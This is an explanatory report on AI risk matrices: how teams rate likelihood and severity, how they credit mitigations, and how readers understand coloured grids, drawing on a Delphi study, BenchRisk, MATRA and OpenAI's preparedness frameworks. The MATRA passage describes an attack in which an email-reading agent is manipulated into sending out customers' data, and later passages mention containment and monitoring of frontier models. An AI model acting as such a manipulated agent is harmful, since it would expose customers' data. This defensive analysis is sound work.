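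Everyone then rates the harms again alone because people sometimes give way in a meeting without changing their minds. The leak now gets a 3 for likelihood and scores 12. Four people rate the severity of the wrong answers as 4 and the finance manager rates it as 3, so the median score is 16. This is above the council's limit of 12, so the council cannot launch the chatbot in its current form.

Finally, the council records the ratings, their range and the reasons behind them. It includes the finance manager's dissenting view that most residents would check with an adviser before giving up on a claim, and notes what would settle the disagreement, such as phoning 50 trial users a month later. Without this record, next year's team would see a score of 16 and not know what it depended on.

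Raters sometimes still disagree after a second round, so the team should decide before any rating begins how it will choose the official rating. It could use the median, or the higher rating, which Australian officials must use when they disagree.

### A trial with AI professionals

Jung and colleagues tried their version with 15 professionals who had worked on AI products, divided into four teams. Acting as employees of a fictional company, each team assessed six ideas for AI in education. Participants rated each idea as high, medium or low on 15 questions about value, feasibility, cost and harm, then saw everyone's answers side by side. Finally, each team placed the ideas on a two-by-two grid of risk against benefit. The teams had to turn several opinions into one position, as they would with a likelihood and severity matrix.

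The researchers designed the workshop to last an hour. Participants had 15 minutes to rate three ideas individually and 10 minutes to discuss them, then did the same for the other three. In early pilots with less structure, a team could spend an hour on one idea.

All four teams put an AI exam proctor and a system for evaluating teachers in the high-risk, low-benefit corner. They agreed quickly about risks but argued about benefits, often asking "but benefits for whom?" An essay-marking tool, for instance, would help teachers, but schools would pay for it. Participants said they had lacked confidence when rating alone, and many changed their first assessments after hearing their teammates' reasons.

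This evidence is encouraging but weak. The researchers deliberately included some high-risk ideas, drawing on a database of AI incidents, so a few may have been easy to reject. They also had no comparison teams that went straight to discussion, so the study doesn't show whether private rating stops the loudest or most senior person from dominating.

The teams also included no real bosses. Participants who helped choose projects in their own jobs said that board members or investors often overrode the final decision in favour of ambitious, high-risk ideas. Private rating sheets cannot prevent that, but a written record of dissent at least shows what the board overruled.

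### The 272-expert Delphi study

In a Delphi study, people rate items, compare their ratings and rate again, all without meeting. Hundreds can take part, and because they are anonymous, nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks, ranging from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

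The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's ratings along with anonymous comments, and could change their answers. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

To rate severity, each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels instead of choosing one. This suits a risk that will probably do modest harm but might do enormous harm, because a single rating could show only one of these outcomes. The scale had anchors for ten kinds of harm, including these three.

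| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
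| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Some of these equivalences are hard to accept. Election interference is rated at the same level as a $10,000 loss. A $100 billion loss is rated as catastrophic as a million deaths, which works out at $100,000 per death, far below the values that rich countries' governments use to assess safety measures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

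The experts rated each risk for a five-year period under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further AI-specific mitigations. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic mitigations, both estimates fell to 12%. Three other risks also stayed above 10%: environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the centralisation of power (11%). The estimate for competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, fell from 17% to 7%, and no risk fell below 5%.

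The exact order of the risks means little. The five with the highest average severity all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups, such as developers and the public, were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They agreed more at the extremes of the scale than in the middle, reaching consensus 81% of the time when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable".

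The definition of consensus may partly explain this pattern. At least 90% of ratings had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to equal it (an appendix says more than 50%). If the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half of the ratings must already be 5, whereas a median of 3 doesn't require half of them to be 3.

Most experts rated the expected severity of harm as roughly "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The consensus about who is vulnerable therefore does not support the 10% figures.

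Saeri and colleagues give several reasons for caution about those figures. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be more worried than those who do not, and only 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track completed this one. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The team found its results broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but a forecast of 3% would meet that standard where the panel gave 20%.

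The team deliberately left the scenarios vague because it feared that a specific budget for mitigations would pull everyone's answers towards that number. Experts may therefore have imagined quite different policies. The fall from 21% to 12% reflects whatever each expert had in mind, so it is weak evidence about the effect of any particular measure.

No one estimated the chance that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. Readers cannot work this out by adding up the estimates for the 18 risks, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI-designed bioweapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

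A smaller problem is that experts in the later rounds saw their earlier answers already filled in. This saved time but made it easy to leave a rating unchanged, so stable ratings may not have been carefully considered.

### Mantelero's matrices for fundamental rights

The Delphi panel used one scale for deaths, money and democracy. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, argues against combining fundamental rights in this way. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy a high-risk system, and Mantelero proposes a set of matrices for this assessment. Each right gets its own rating, because strong protection of personal data cannot make up for discrimination.

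The rating has four parameters:

- **Probability:** how likely the adverse consequences are.
- **Exposure:** how much of the group potentially at risk could be affected.
- **Gravity:** how seriously the system would interfere with the right, taking account of vulnerable people.
- **Effort:** how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

One matrix combines probability and exposure into likelihood, another combines gravity and effort into severity, and a third combines likelihood and severity into the overall impact on the right being assessed.

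Exposure is the least familiar of the four. Mantelero would measure it within the affected group. If the council's chatbot misreads most questions from residents with learning disabilities, he would rate exposure as very high, even though they are a small share of all residents. He criticises a model from the Alan Turing Institute for using absolute numbers. Its lowest level covers up to 10,000 people, so a health system that discriminated against all 5,000 patients with a rare disease would get the lowest rating.

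Mantelero prefers the labels "low", "medium", "high" and "very high" to cardinal numbers, which represent measured amounts. No instrument can measure how much a credit-scoring system discriminates the way a sensor measures the temperature of a room. People also tend to do arithmetic with numbers. In the Turing Institute's model, users add a severity score of up to 6 to a likelihood score of up to 4, and Mantelero objects that its designers never justified this 6:4 ratio.

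The cell labels in his own severity matrix show both judgements, such as "Low/VH" for harm that takes little effort to reverse but is very grave. He chose four levels partly because people given an odd number tend to pick the middle one.

Using labels still involves weighting, because somebody has to decide whether "Low/VH" counts as medium or high severity. Mantelero wants experts to design the matrix for each case and record every choice. The record makes their choices easier to challenge, but systems assessed with different matrices are harder to compare.

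Mantelero tried the four parameters at expert meetings in Istanbul in October 2022, Barcelona in June 2023 and Ankara in early 2024. Participants included people from industry, government and data protection authorities, and he reports positive feedback. This suggests that specialists find the parameters sensible, but he reports no figures on whether two groups assessing the same system would give it the same ratings.

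### Bringing in the people affected

In most of these exercises, experts rated harms that would fall mainly on other people. The AI Act does little to change this. The European Parliament wanted deployers to involve representatives of the people affected, but the final text only says, in a recital, that deployers "could" do so. Mantelero calls participation underdeveloped and notes that people an AI system has grouped together may not know it, so it is unclear who could represent them.

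The ethical matrix is a grid with stakeholders on one axis and their concerns on the other. It has no scales for likelihood or severity. Product on Purpose's *Ethical Matrix* traces it to Mepham's work on genetically modified crops in 2000. Others have since used it for fisheries and radioactive waste, and O'Neil and Gunn have used it to audit algorithms. Dataiku's *Algorithmic Stakeholders* describes the version for algorithms, in which the auditor identifies the people the algorithm will affect and asks them what its success or failure would mean to them. A matrix for the council's chatbot might begin like this.

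| Stakeholder | Correct payments | Privacy | Access to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who claim | A wrong answer can lead to rent arrears | A leak exposes incomes and addresses | Answers at any hour, but harder for people who need to talk |
| Benefits officers | More errors to correct | Possible blame for a leak | Fewer routine calls, but possible job losses |
| Landlords | Late rent | Little at stake | Little at stake |

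The grid gives no score or ranking, so it does not show whether the council should launch. It is more useful before the rating workshop, when the council decides whom to invite and which harms to list. For example, the first cell contains the harm that the council's original entry left out.

A written list of stakeholders may help even when they are absent, although it cannot supply facts that only they know. For each idea, Jung and colleagues gave their teams a card that named the "impacted individuals". All four teams rejected the teacher evaluation system, largely because of the harm to teachers, who would neither use it nor pay for it.

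The list of risks that stakeholders start with also affects which risks they identify. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) asked 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries, in 11 teams, to think of risks from AI companions. Some teams started with a list written by AI practitioners. Others started with a list from language models playing different stakeholders, and they identified more risks, especially systemic ones. A council that asks residents to comment on its own list may therefore hear mostly about risks it had already considered.

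All of the teams in that study were made up of users, and they listed risks without rating them. To find out whether affected people change the ratings, researchers would have to ask developers and affected people to rate the same harms on the same scales, then compare the results, which none of these studies did. For now, the reasons for inviting the resident and the charity adviser are fairness and their knowledge, not any measured effect.

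### Changing a rating or changing the matrix

A rating should change when the risk changes or when somebody learns something new about it. Mantelero recommends a fresh assessment whenever technological, social or contextual changes affect the level of risk or how well the mitigations work. The council would need to reassess if the chatbot got a new language model, if it started answering council tax questions, or if another council with the same supplier had a leak. Closing the old test account would also call for a reassessment, and would probably bring the council's own leak risk back down to a score of 8. The council should review every rating once a year in any case, because its likelihoods cover only one year.

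Stakeholders should change the matrix's anchors, rows or bands only because it measures risks badly. Warning signs include raters repeatedly interpreting the same anchor differently, or many risks falling in the same cell.

Saeri and colleagues found two faults of this kind in their severity scale. Their draft set the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, but pilot tests with six experts showed this was too low, since some risks already cause more damage every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion without extending the level below, so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither "severe" nor "catastrophic". The scale also had no anchors for harm to AI systems themselves. Experts struggled to rate that risk, and the team left the results out of its main charts.

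Sometimes the axes need revising too. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) built seven matrices to help teams spot AI projects in which the model is unlikely to perform as well as the task requires. They started from 774 examples of AI systems, and five researchers met weekly for 12 months to merge and split the factors behind the failures. They then tested the matrices against real counter-examples, with feedback from about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers. Few organisations could put in this much effort, but any organisation could look for a few known failures that its matrix would have rated green.

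Changing a matrix after rating the risks can hide a problem. Suppose the council raised the threshold for a "major" financial loss from £200,000 to £600,000. The £500,000 leak would become "moderate" and its score would fall from 8 to 6, a score the council accepts without action.

People who want the project to launch should not approve changes to the matrix. After any change, the council should rate every risk again and publish the old and new results together for a year. Otherwise, someone comparing this year's colours with last year's could not tell whether the chatbot had become safer or the scale had become more lenient.

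## How do colours show individual risks and the effect of mitigations?

People who took no part in rating the risks, such as the councillors who will decide whether to launch the chatbot, want to know how bad each risk is and how much the proposed safeguards help. Many organisations use colour to show both, displaying each risk once at its inherent level and again at its residual level.

Suppose the council colours scores up to 6 green, scores from 8 to 12 yellow and anything higher red. It then has a benefits officer check every answer about eligibility before the resident sees it. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* suggests rules on human involvement as one treatment for poor accuracy.

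The council's original entry for wrong answers counted only staff time, and had a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 2. The team estimates that the check would cut the chance of a staff bill of that size from 60% to 15%. This would lower the likelihood from 4 to 2 and the score from 8 to 4, changing the entry from yellow to green. The workshop's rewritten entry, which includes residents' losses, would fall from 16 to 8 and change from red to yellow.

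### Markers, arrows, paired grids and registers

The simplest display is a marker in a coloured cell. This grid has two markers for the original entry, one for the risk before the human check and one for the risk after it.

| Likelihood | 1. Negligible | 2. Minor | 3. Moderate | 4. Major | 5. Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Almost certain | 5 green | 10 yellow | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
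| 4. Likely | 4 green | **8 yellow: before** | 12 yellow | 16 red | 20 red |
| 3. Possible | 3 green | 6 green | 9 yellow | 12 yellow | 15 red |
| 2. Unlikely | 2 green | **4 green: after** | 6 green | 8 yellow | 10 yellow |
| 1. Rare | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 green |

A single marker shows a risk at one moment, so the caption has to specify whether that is before or after mitigations. The marker's position within its cell has no meaning, because the team chose only a row and a column, but a marker near the edge of a yellow cell can still make the risk look as if it is about to become red.

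An arrow between the two markers shows the direction of the change. On this grid, the arrow for the human check points straight down because the check lowers likelihood. The arrow for the retailer's cap on refunds pointed left because the cap lowered severity. The score alone doesn't show this difference, since 8 could also fall to 4 if severity dropped from 2 to 1. Arrows also help a team find gaps, because if they all point down, nobody has planned what to do if the harm happens anyway. The UK government similarly calls a clear response plan an important but often overlooked option.

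Arrows get tangled once there are more than about ten, so some organisations draw two grids side by side, one for inherent risk and one for residual risk. A director can quickly see, for example, that six risks were red and one still is. Tracing a particular risk takes longer because the reader has to find its label in both grids, and a risk that got worse is easy to miss when most others improved.

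The fourth display is a risk register, a list with one row per risk, with a coloured column for each rating.

| Risk | Before | Mitigation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, including residents' losses | 16 red | Officer checks eligibility answers | 8 yellow |
| Data leak | 12 yellow | Council closes the old test account | 8 yellow |

A register can list hundreds of risks and name who is responsible for each mitigation, but it doesn't show the direction of the arrow unless it also lists the likelihood and severity levels. In the leak row, the score fell by a third but both cells are yellow, so a reader who looks only at the colours will think that closing the account achieved nothing.

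### What the bands hide

A grid shows the effect of a mitigation only if the risk moves to a different level. The UK scale puts a likelihood of 50% to 80% at level 4, 20% to 50% at level 3 and 5% to 20% at level 2. The table below compares two hypothetical mitigations for a harm that would cost £100,000 (severity level 3).

| Likelihood | Level | Score | Colour | Fall in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
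| 79% to 51% | 4 to 4 | 12 to 12 | Yellow to yellow | £28,000 |
| 21% to 19% | 3 to 2 | 9 to 6 | Yellow to green | £2,000 |

The first mitigation does fourteen times as much good as the second, but the risk stays in the same cell of the grid. The second moves the risk down a level and turns it green. If both cost the same, a manager with a target for reducing the number of yellow risks would choose the second.

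The second change is also too small for the council's staff to detect, so the colour may depend on how someone rounded a guess. At exactly 20%, the published scale doesn't determine the level, because 20% is both the top of level 2 and the bottom of level 3.

Scores that do change can also misrepresent how much the risk fell. The human check halved the score for the original entry, but by the council's own estimates the expected loss fell by three-quarters, from £18,000 to £4,500. A fall from level 4 to level 2 looks identical whether it is as small as 50% to 20%, which removes 60% of the risk, or as large as 80% to 5%, which removes 94%.

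The bottom level of the UK scale is so wide that it also hides large reductions in the chance of a catastrophe. If a safeguard cut that chance from 4% to 0.04%, the risk would stay in the same level and the arrow showing the change would have no length. A developer that used this scale to decide which safeguards to fund would see no benefit from the most important ones.

The easiest remedy is to print the estimates beside the colours, such as "60% to 15%, yellow to green". This takes a little more space but shows readers whether a change of colour reflects a large improvement or a risk that was already near the boundary. Printing the estimates doesn't make them more accurate, so where the team is unsure, a range would show the uncertainty better than a single figure.

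### Too much credit for mitigations

The residual column is usually more persuasive than the inherent column, and it is easier to get wrong. A residual rating combines the inherent rating, which is a judgement about the system, with a judgement about how well a safeguard will work. The people who make this second judgement often want the project to go ahead.

Teams can lower a risk rating by counting a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, as the superseded Australian pilot allowed. If a risk was rated medium or higher, the Australian Government's *Threshold assessment* let officials amend the system's scope, function or controls until the rating was low. This is sensible if officials change the system itself, but where planned controls count, they can lower the rating just by editing the form. If the council launches in April and the officer starts work in July, the original entry should score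 8 for those three months, but the register shows 4. A third column would fix this by letting the register show inherent, current and target risk separately.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, AI developers also tend to commit to "developing" mitigations instead of specifying them in advance, and for loss of control they typically describe open research directions. Raters cannot give a research direction a meaningful residual rating because they may each imagine different safeguards, as the experts in the Delphi study may have done with "pragmatic mitigations".

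A safeguard can be weaker than its designers hoped. The same rating exercise recommends key control indicators, which are measurable signs of whether a mitigation is working, each with a required threshold. The council could slip known wrong answers into the officer's queue every month and require the officer to catch, say, 80% of them. If the officer caught fewer, the risk would go back to its old colour until somebody fixed the problem.

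A team can also count one effect twice. This entry is about a bill of roughly £30,000. The human check leaves fewer errors to put right, which makes a bill of that size less likely, and the team has already lowered the likelihood to 2 for that reason. If it also lowered the severity from 2 to 1 because fewer errors would mean a smaller bill, the score would wrongly be 2 instead of 4.

The same measure often appears in several rows. The human check might lower the ratings for wrong answers, rude replies and replies that include another resident's address. The lower ratings are fair if the officer catches all three, but an officer checking benefit rules may not notice that an address belongs to a stranger. The bigger problem is that all three ratings now depend on one person, so the risks return to their old levels together when the officer is ill. A register that treats each row separately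 doesn't show this. The council could sort its register by mitigation to find the measures that support the most ratings, then rate the rows that rely on each measure again as if it had failed.

Two measures against the same risk can fail together as well. Suppose the council adds an automatic checker before the officer, and each of them misses one wrong answer in ten. It is tempting to conclude that only one in a hundred gets past both. The correct formula is:

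P(both miss) = P(checker misses) × P(officer misses | checker misses)

The last term is the chance that the officer misses an error that the checker has already missed. It equals one in ten only if the officer's misses are unrelated to the checker's. But both may miss errors in answers to unusual questions, and the officer may read an answer less carefully after seeing that the checker approved it. If the officer misses six in ten of the errors that the checker let through, six wrong answers in a hundred reach residents, which is six times as many as the simple calculation gives.

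Finally, a mitigation can create new risks. The officer has to open existing claims to check answers about them, which gives one more person access to residents' incomes and addresses. If this raised the likelihood of a leak from 2 to 3, the leak's score would go from 8 to 12. The score for wrong answers would have dropped to 4, but the highest score in the register would have risen.

The check also makes people wait. A resident who asks a question at 8pm might get an answer at 9am, and the UK scale rates a delay of 8 to 24 hours in access to a service as "major". This would happen almost every night, so the new row would score 5 × 4 = 20, which is red. That seems far too high for a late reply about housing benefit, and the council might reasonably change the anchor. It would not have had that discussion if it had re-rated only the row the check was meant to improve.

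### BenchRisk

Some researchers have specified exactly how much credit a mitigation should get. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a system that rates benchmarks, the standard tests people use to compare language models. The team examined 26 benchmarks and listed 196 mitigations for 57 failure modes, which are ways a benchmark could give its users faulty information for a real decision.

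Every failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1.0, as if it were certain to happen, and a severity between 0 and 1 that experts have estimated. Each mitigation then removes a fixed share of whatever likelihood or severity is left:

new likelihood = old likelihood × (1 − reduction)

Two mitigations that each halve the likelihood lower it from 1.0 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The benchmark receives points equal to the fall in likelihood multiplied by severity.

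For example, developers can game a benchmark if they can run it as often as they like. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8. Restricting such runs reduces the likelihood by 0.7, so the risk falls from 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the benchmark gets 0.56 points, which the team rounds to 0.6. A benchmark that doesn't restrict runs gets no points. The final scores range from 0 (no risk mitigated) to 100 (all known risk mitigated), so higher scores are better, unlike on the council's grid.

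Starting at 1.0 is sensible because a benchmark gets no credit until its makers can name a mitigation, whereas a council can start with a low rating because the risk feels remote. However, 1.0 is a convention, not an estimate, so the final 0.25 does not represent a 25% probability.

Multiplying the reductions also assumes that each mitigation works equally well whatever the others have already caught. If the council applied the same arithmetic to its 60% estimate, two measures that each halved the chance of a large bill would bring it to 15%, which is level 2. But if the second measure mostly caught the same errors as the first, the chance would stay near 30%, which is level 3. The formula can also reward adding many weak mitigations, since ten that each remove a fifth of the likelihood leave only 11% of it.

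Experts judge the size of each reduction and whether a benchmark has adopted each mitigation. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. Their overall agreement was moderate, at 0.53 where 1 would be perfect. McGregor and colleagues expect benchmark makers to score themselves in future, because they know their own work best, and will not require them to supply evidence. A maker could therefore claim credit for a mitigation that does not work in practice, which is the error that the starting value of 1.0 guards against.

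### MATRA

For AI agents, *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with the controls a system already has and rates how likely an attack is to succeed despite them. Assessors don't have to imagine the system without controls. The rating also applies to a particular configuration, so a team can score the system, change a control and score it again.

For each route an attacker could take, assessors rate how well the attacker's skills match the route's demands as low, moderate or high. They use the same scale to rate the residual likelihood of success, which is high if no control applies and lower if effective controls do. A lookup table combines the two ratings into a likelihood for that route. For accidents, assessors replace the skill rating with an estimate of how often the fault occurs by itself.

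An attack usually has several objectives, such as taking control of the agent and then getting data out. Each objective takes the likelihood of its easiest route, because an attacker will choose that one. The attack as a whole takes the likelihood of its least likely objective, because the attack fails if any objective does. A three-by-three matrix then combines this likelihood with impact (severity) to give a score from 1 ("very low") to 9 ("very high").

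The researchers tried this on an agent that reads a small company's customer emails, where the risk was to customers' personal data. With the default settings, the risk scored 9. Isolating the agent's commands from the network blocked one way of getting data out, but others remained, so the score stayed at 9. It fell to 3 only after the researchers added two controls on outgoing messages. The attacker's chance of manipulating the agent stayed high throughout, and the score fell because the attacker could no longer easily get the data out.

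Under BenchRisk's arithmetic, the first control would have counted as reducing the risk somewhat. Van hamme and colleagues give it no credit, which is right when an attacker can switch routes. Partial credit makes more sense for accidental errors, because nobody is looking for a way round the safeguards. The council could therefore use BenchRisk's rule for wrong answers and Van hamme and colleagues' rule for deliberate attempts to steal data.

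Taking the highest and lowest values also causes errors. If an attacker tried five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, but the highest single value would still be 20%. The researchers acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact, and they recommend looking at all the feasible routes as well as the easiest one. The lookup tables also rely on expert judgement, and with only three levels they hide small improvements, as the council's grid does.

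### OpenAI's scorecards

The scorecard in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the clearest before-and-after display from a frontier developer. It was a short list of risks, with one column for ratings before mitigation and another for ratings after. OpenAI filled in the scorecard with made-up ratings as an example.

| Category | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
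| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Low | Low |
| Persuasion | Medium | Low |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Low |
| Unknown unknowns | Low | Low |

The scale had four levels, from low to critical. Most of the definitions described what a model could do, so the scorecard was not a risk matrix. In cybersecurity, for example, a model was "medium" if it made attackers much more productive at key tasks, such as by more than halving the time those tasks took.

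OpenAI planned to fill in both columns by running the same tests on different versions of the model. For the first column, it would test versions without safeguards, including some it had trained specifically for the misuse in question. For the second, it would test the model with safeguards in place, again looking for the worst case it knew how to produce. This is much better than asking a team how well it expects a safeguard to work, because a team can only test a safeguard it has already built.

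OpenAI used the two columns for different decisions. It would deploy a model only if every rating after mitigation was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if every one was high or lower. A rating of high or critical before mitigation called for stronger security, even if every rating after mitigation was low, because a thief who copied the model could get round its safeguards.

However, the tests could not measure every mitigation OpenAI had in mind. The company suggested that restricting a model to trusted users might be enough to lower its rating. That could well make the world safer, but it would not change the model's capabilities or test results.

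### What the 2025 revision changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed this difficulty by separating capabilities from safeguards. OpenAI explains in its change log that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. A model now either reaches a capability threshold or doesn't. "High" means that it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could open up an unprecedented kind of route. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and made AI self-improvement a separate category.

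OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) renames the scorecard "Capabilities Reports" and adds a Safeguards Report to accompany them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen and the safeguards against each, gives evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assesses the residual risk. An internal advisory group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

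This gives more weight to measures such as monitoring, which don't change a model's abilities. It also calls for the reasoning that a coloured cell leaves out. But outsiders no longer have a simple post-mitigation rating to compare across models, and "sufficiently" is not defined numerically.

OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no operational part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that every decent model would be at least medium by then, but argues that the lower levels helped people think about how capable different models were. This is a good argument for displaying them, because with only two thresholds, a harmless model looks the same as one just short of High, and readers get no warning that a model is approaching that threshold.

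### OpenAI's practice in late 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For cyberattacks and weapons, tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical, and tier 1 covers less capable models. OpenAI writes that it estimates the two axes of a risk matrix, severity and probability of harm, in all three areas, but it defines the tiers by capability. It treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule this out. To accept the residual risk, it documents a justification, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop being valid, and a coloured cell cannot show these conditions.

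In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical capability threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold and would need stronger safeguards for release.

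Under the 2023 scheme, a model rated critical before mitigation could be released to the public only if its rating after mitigation was medium or lower. Astra's label describes its capabilities, so it stays Critical however good the safeguards are. A reader who took "Critical" to mean the risk remaining after mitigation would conclude that OpenAI was releasing a model it considered intolerably dangerous. The label also gives no grounds for assuming that the safeguards have dealt with the danger.

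OpenAI has since put more weight on written arguments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) groups safeguards by the stage of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments; during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour; and after release, it guards against misuse and misalignment at scale. Grouping safeguards by stage is a useful addition to a before-and-after display, because a model that is safe in an isolated environment may not be safe on a company's network, and one residual rating cannot describe both.

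### The Shanghai zones

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI published in July 2025, uses colours more directly. A yellow line marks an early warning, and a red line marks a danger that the two organisations consider intolerable. The lines create three zones. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone as normal while monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, developers must suspend its development, deployment or both.

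Each colour thus comes with an action, which OpenAI's old low and medium levels lacked. A model gets a separate zone for each area of risk, so the same model can be green for cyberattacks and yellow for persuasion. The zones are not bands on a grid of likelihood and severity.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report that accompanied the framework, tested the leading models of mid-2025 and found none in the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks, and most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation. Much more capable models have come out since, so these results are now mainly of interest as an example of the display.

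For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone. For persuasion, by contrast, the tests showed that models could influence people. Developers need to mitigate a danger that tests have shown, but when evidence is missing they first need to test more. A developer could use solid yellow for demonstrated risks and yellow stripes for risks that have not been ruled out.

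## Do readers understand the matrix, and does colour bias them?

The council's team knows what every row and colour on its grid means because it argued over them, but the councillors who vote on the chatbot see only the finished grid. Experiments suggest that readers like them can find a risk on a matrix easily enough, but struggle to judge how much worse one risk is than another. Colour may also lead them to favour safeguards that move a risk from yellow to green, even when other safeguards do as much good.

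### A matrix against a paragraph of text

The best evidence on comprehension comes from two online experiments in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021). In the first, 1,426 people, matched to the UK population by age and sex, read about imaginary flood risks labelled A and B. Each person saw the risks in one of four randomly assigned formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text.

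The scales came from the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats to the country. Each level of likelihood was five times the one below it, from under 0.2% to over 25%. Severity ran from "limited" to "catastrophic" and also rose fivefold at each level.

Participants answered eight basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, and 18 harder ones that required them to compare risks. For example, they read about two flood-defence projects and decided which had reduced the likelihood of a flood more.

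Most people could read the matrix. Those given the standard matrix got an average of 6.8 of the eight basic questions right, compared with 6.5 for those given text. On the harder questions, they averaged 7.6 and 7.2 out of 18, a difference that could be due to chance. People given the matrix with growing cells averaged slightly more, at 7.75, and their advantage over those given text was statistically significant but tiny.

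This result is weaker evidence against matrices than it sounds, because each matrix showed only one or two risks. A paragraph can describe two risks clearly, but most organisations draw a matrix when they have more like eleven, and a paragraph describing that many would be much harder to use. In the second experiment, when Sutherland and colleagues combined the basic and harder questions, people with a standard matrix scored significantly higher than people with text (14.0 against 12.9 out of 24).

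### Why the axis labels matter

In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, a much simpler change produced a much bigger improvement. Half the participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the other half saw the same levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the last. The average score on the harder questions was 7.61 out of 18 with the ordinary labels and 10.39 with the new ones.

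With the ordinary labels, people had to remember the fivefold rule and apply it themselves. Suppose one project cuts the chance of a flood from 15% to 3%, and another cuts the chance of a different flood from 0.6% to 0.12%. The first flood drops from level 4 to level 3 and the second from level 2 to level 1, so both projects seem to reduce the likelihood by the same amount, one level. With the new labels, the first drops from 125 to 25 and the second from 5 to 1. The reductions are 100 and 4, so a reader can see that the first project removes 25 times as much probability (12 percentage points compared with 0.48).

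Some of the questions were about how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could almost read the answers off the new labels. When Sutherland and colleagues repeated the analysis without those questions, most of the benefit remained. The new labels also helped people who had used risk matrices before.

The experiment also varied the shape of the cells and whether the key explaining each level was beside the display or on its axes (or, in the text version, in the sentences). These are the average scores out of 18.

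| Axis labels | Position of the key | Standard matrix | Matrix with growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Integrated | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Integrated | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

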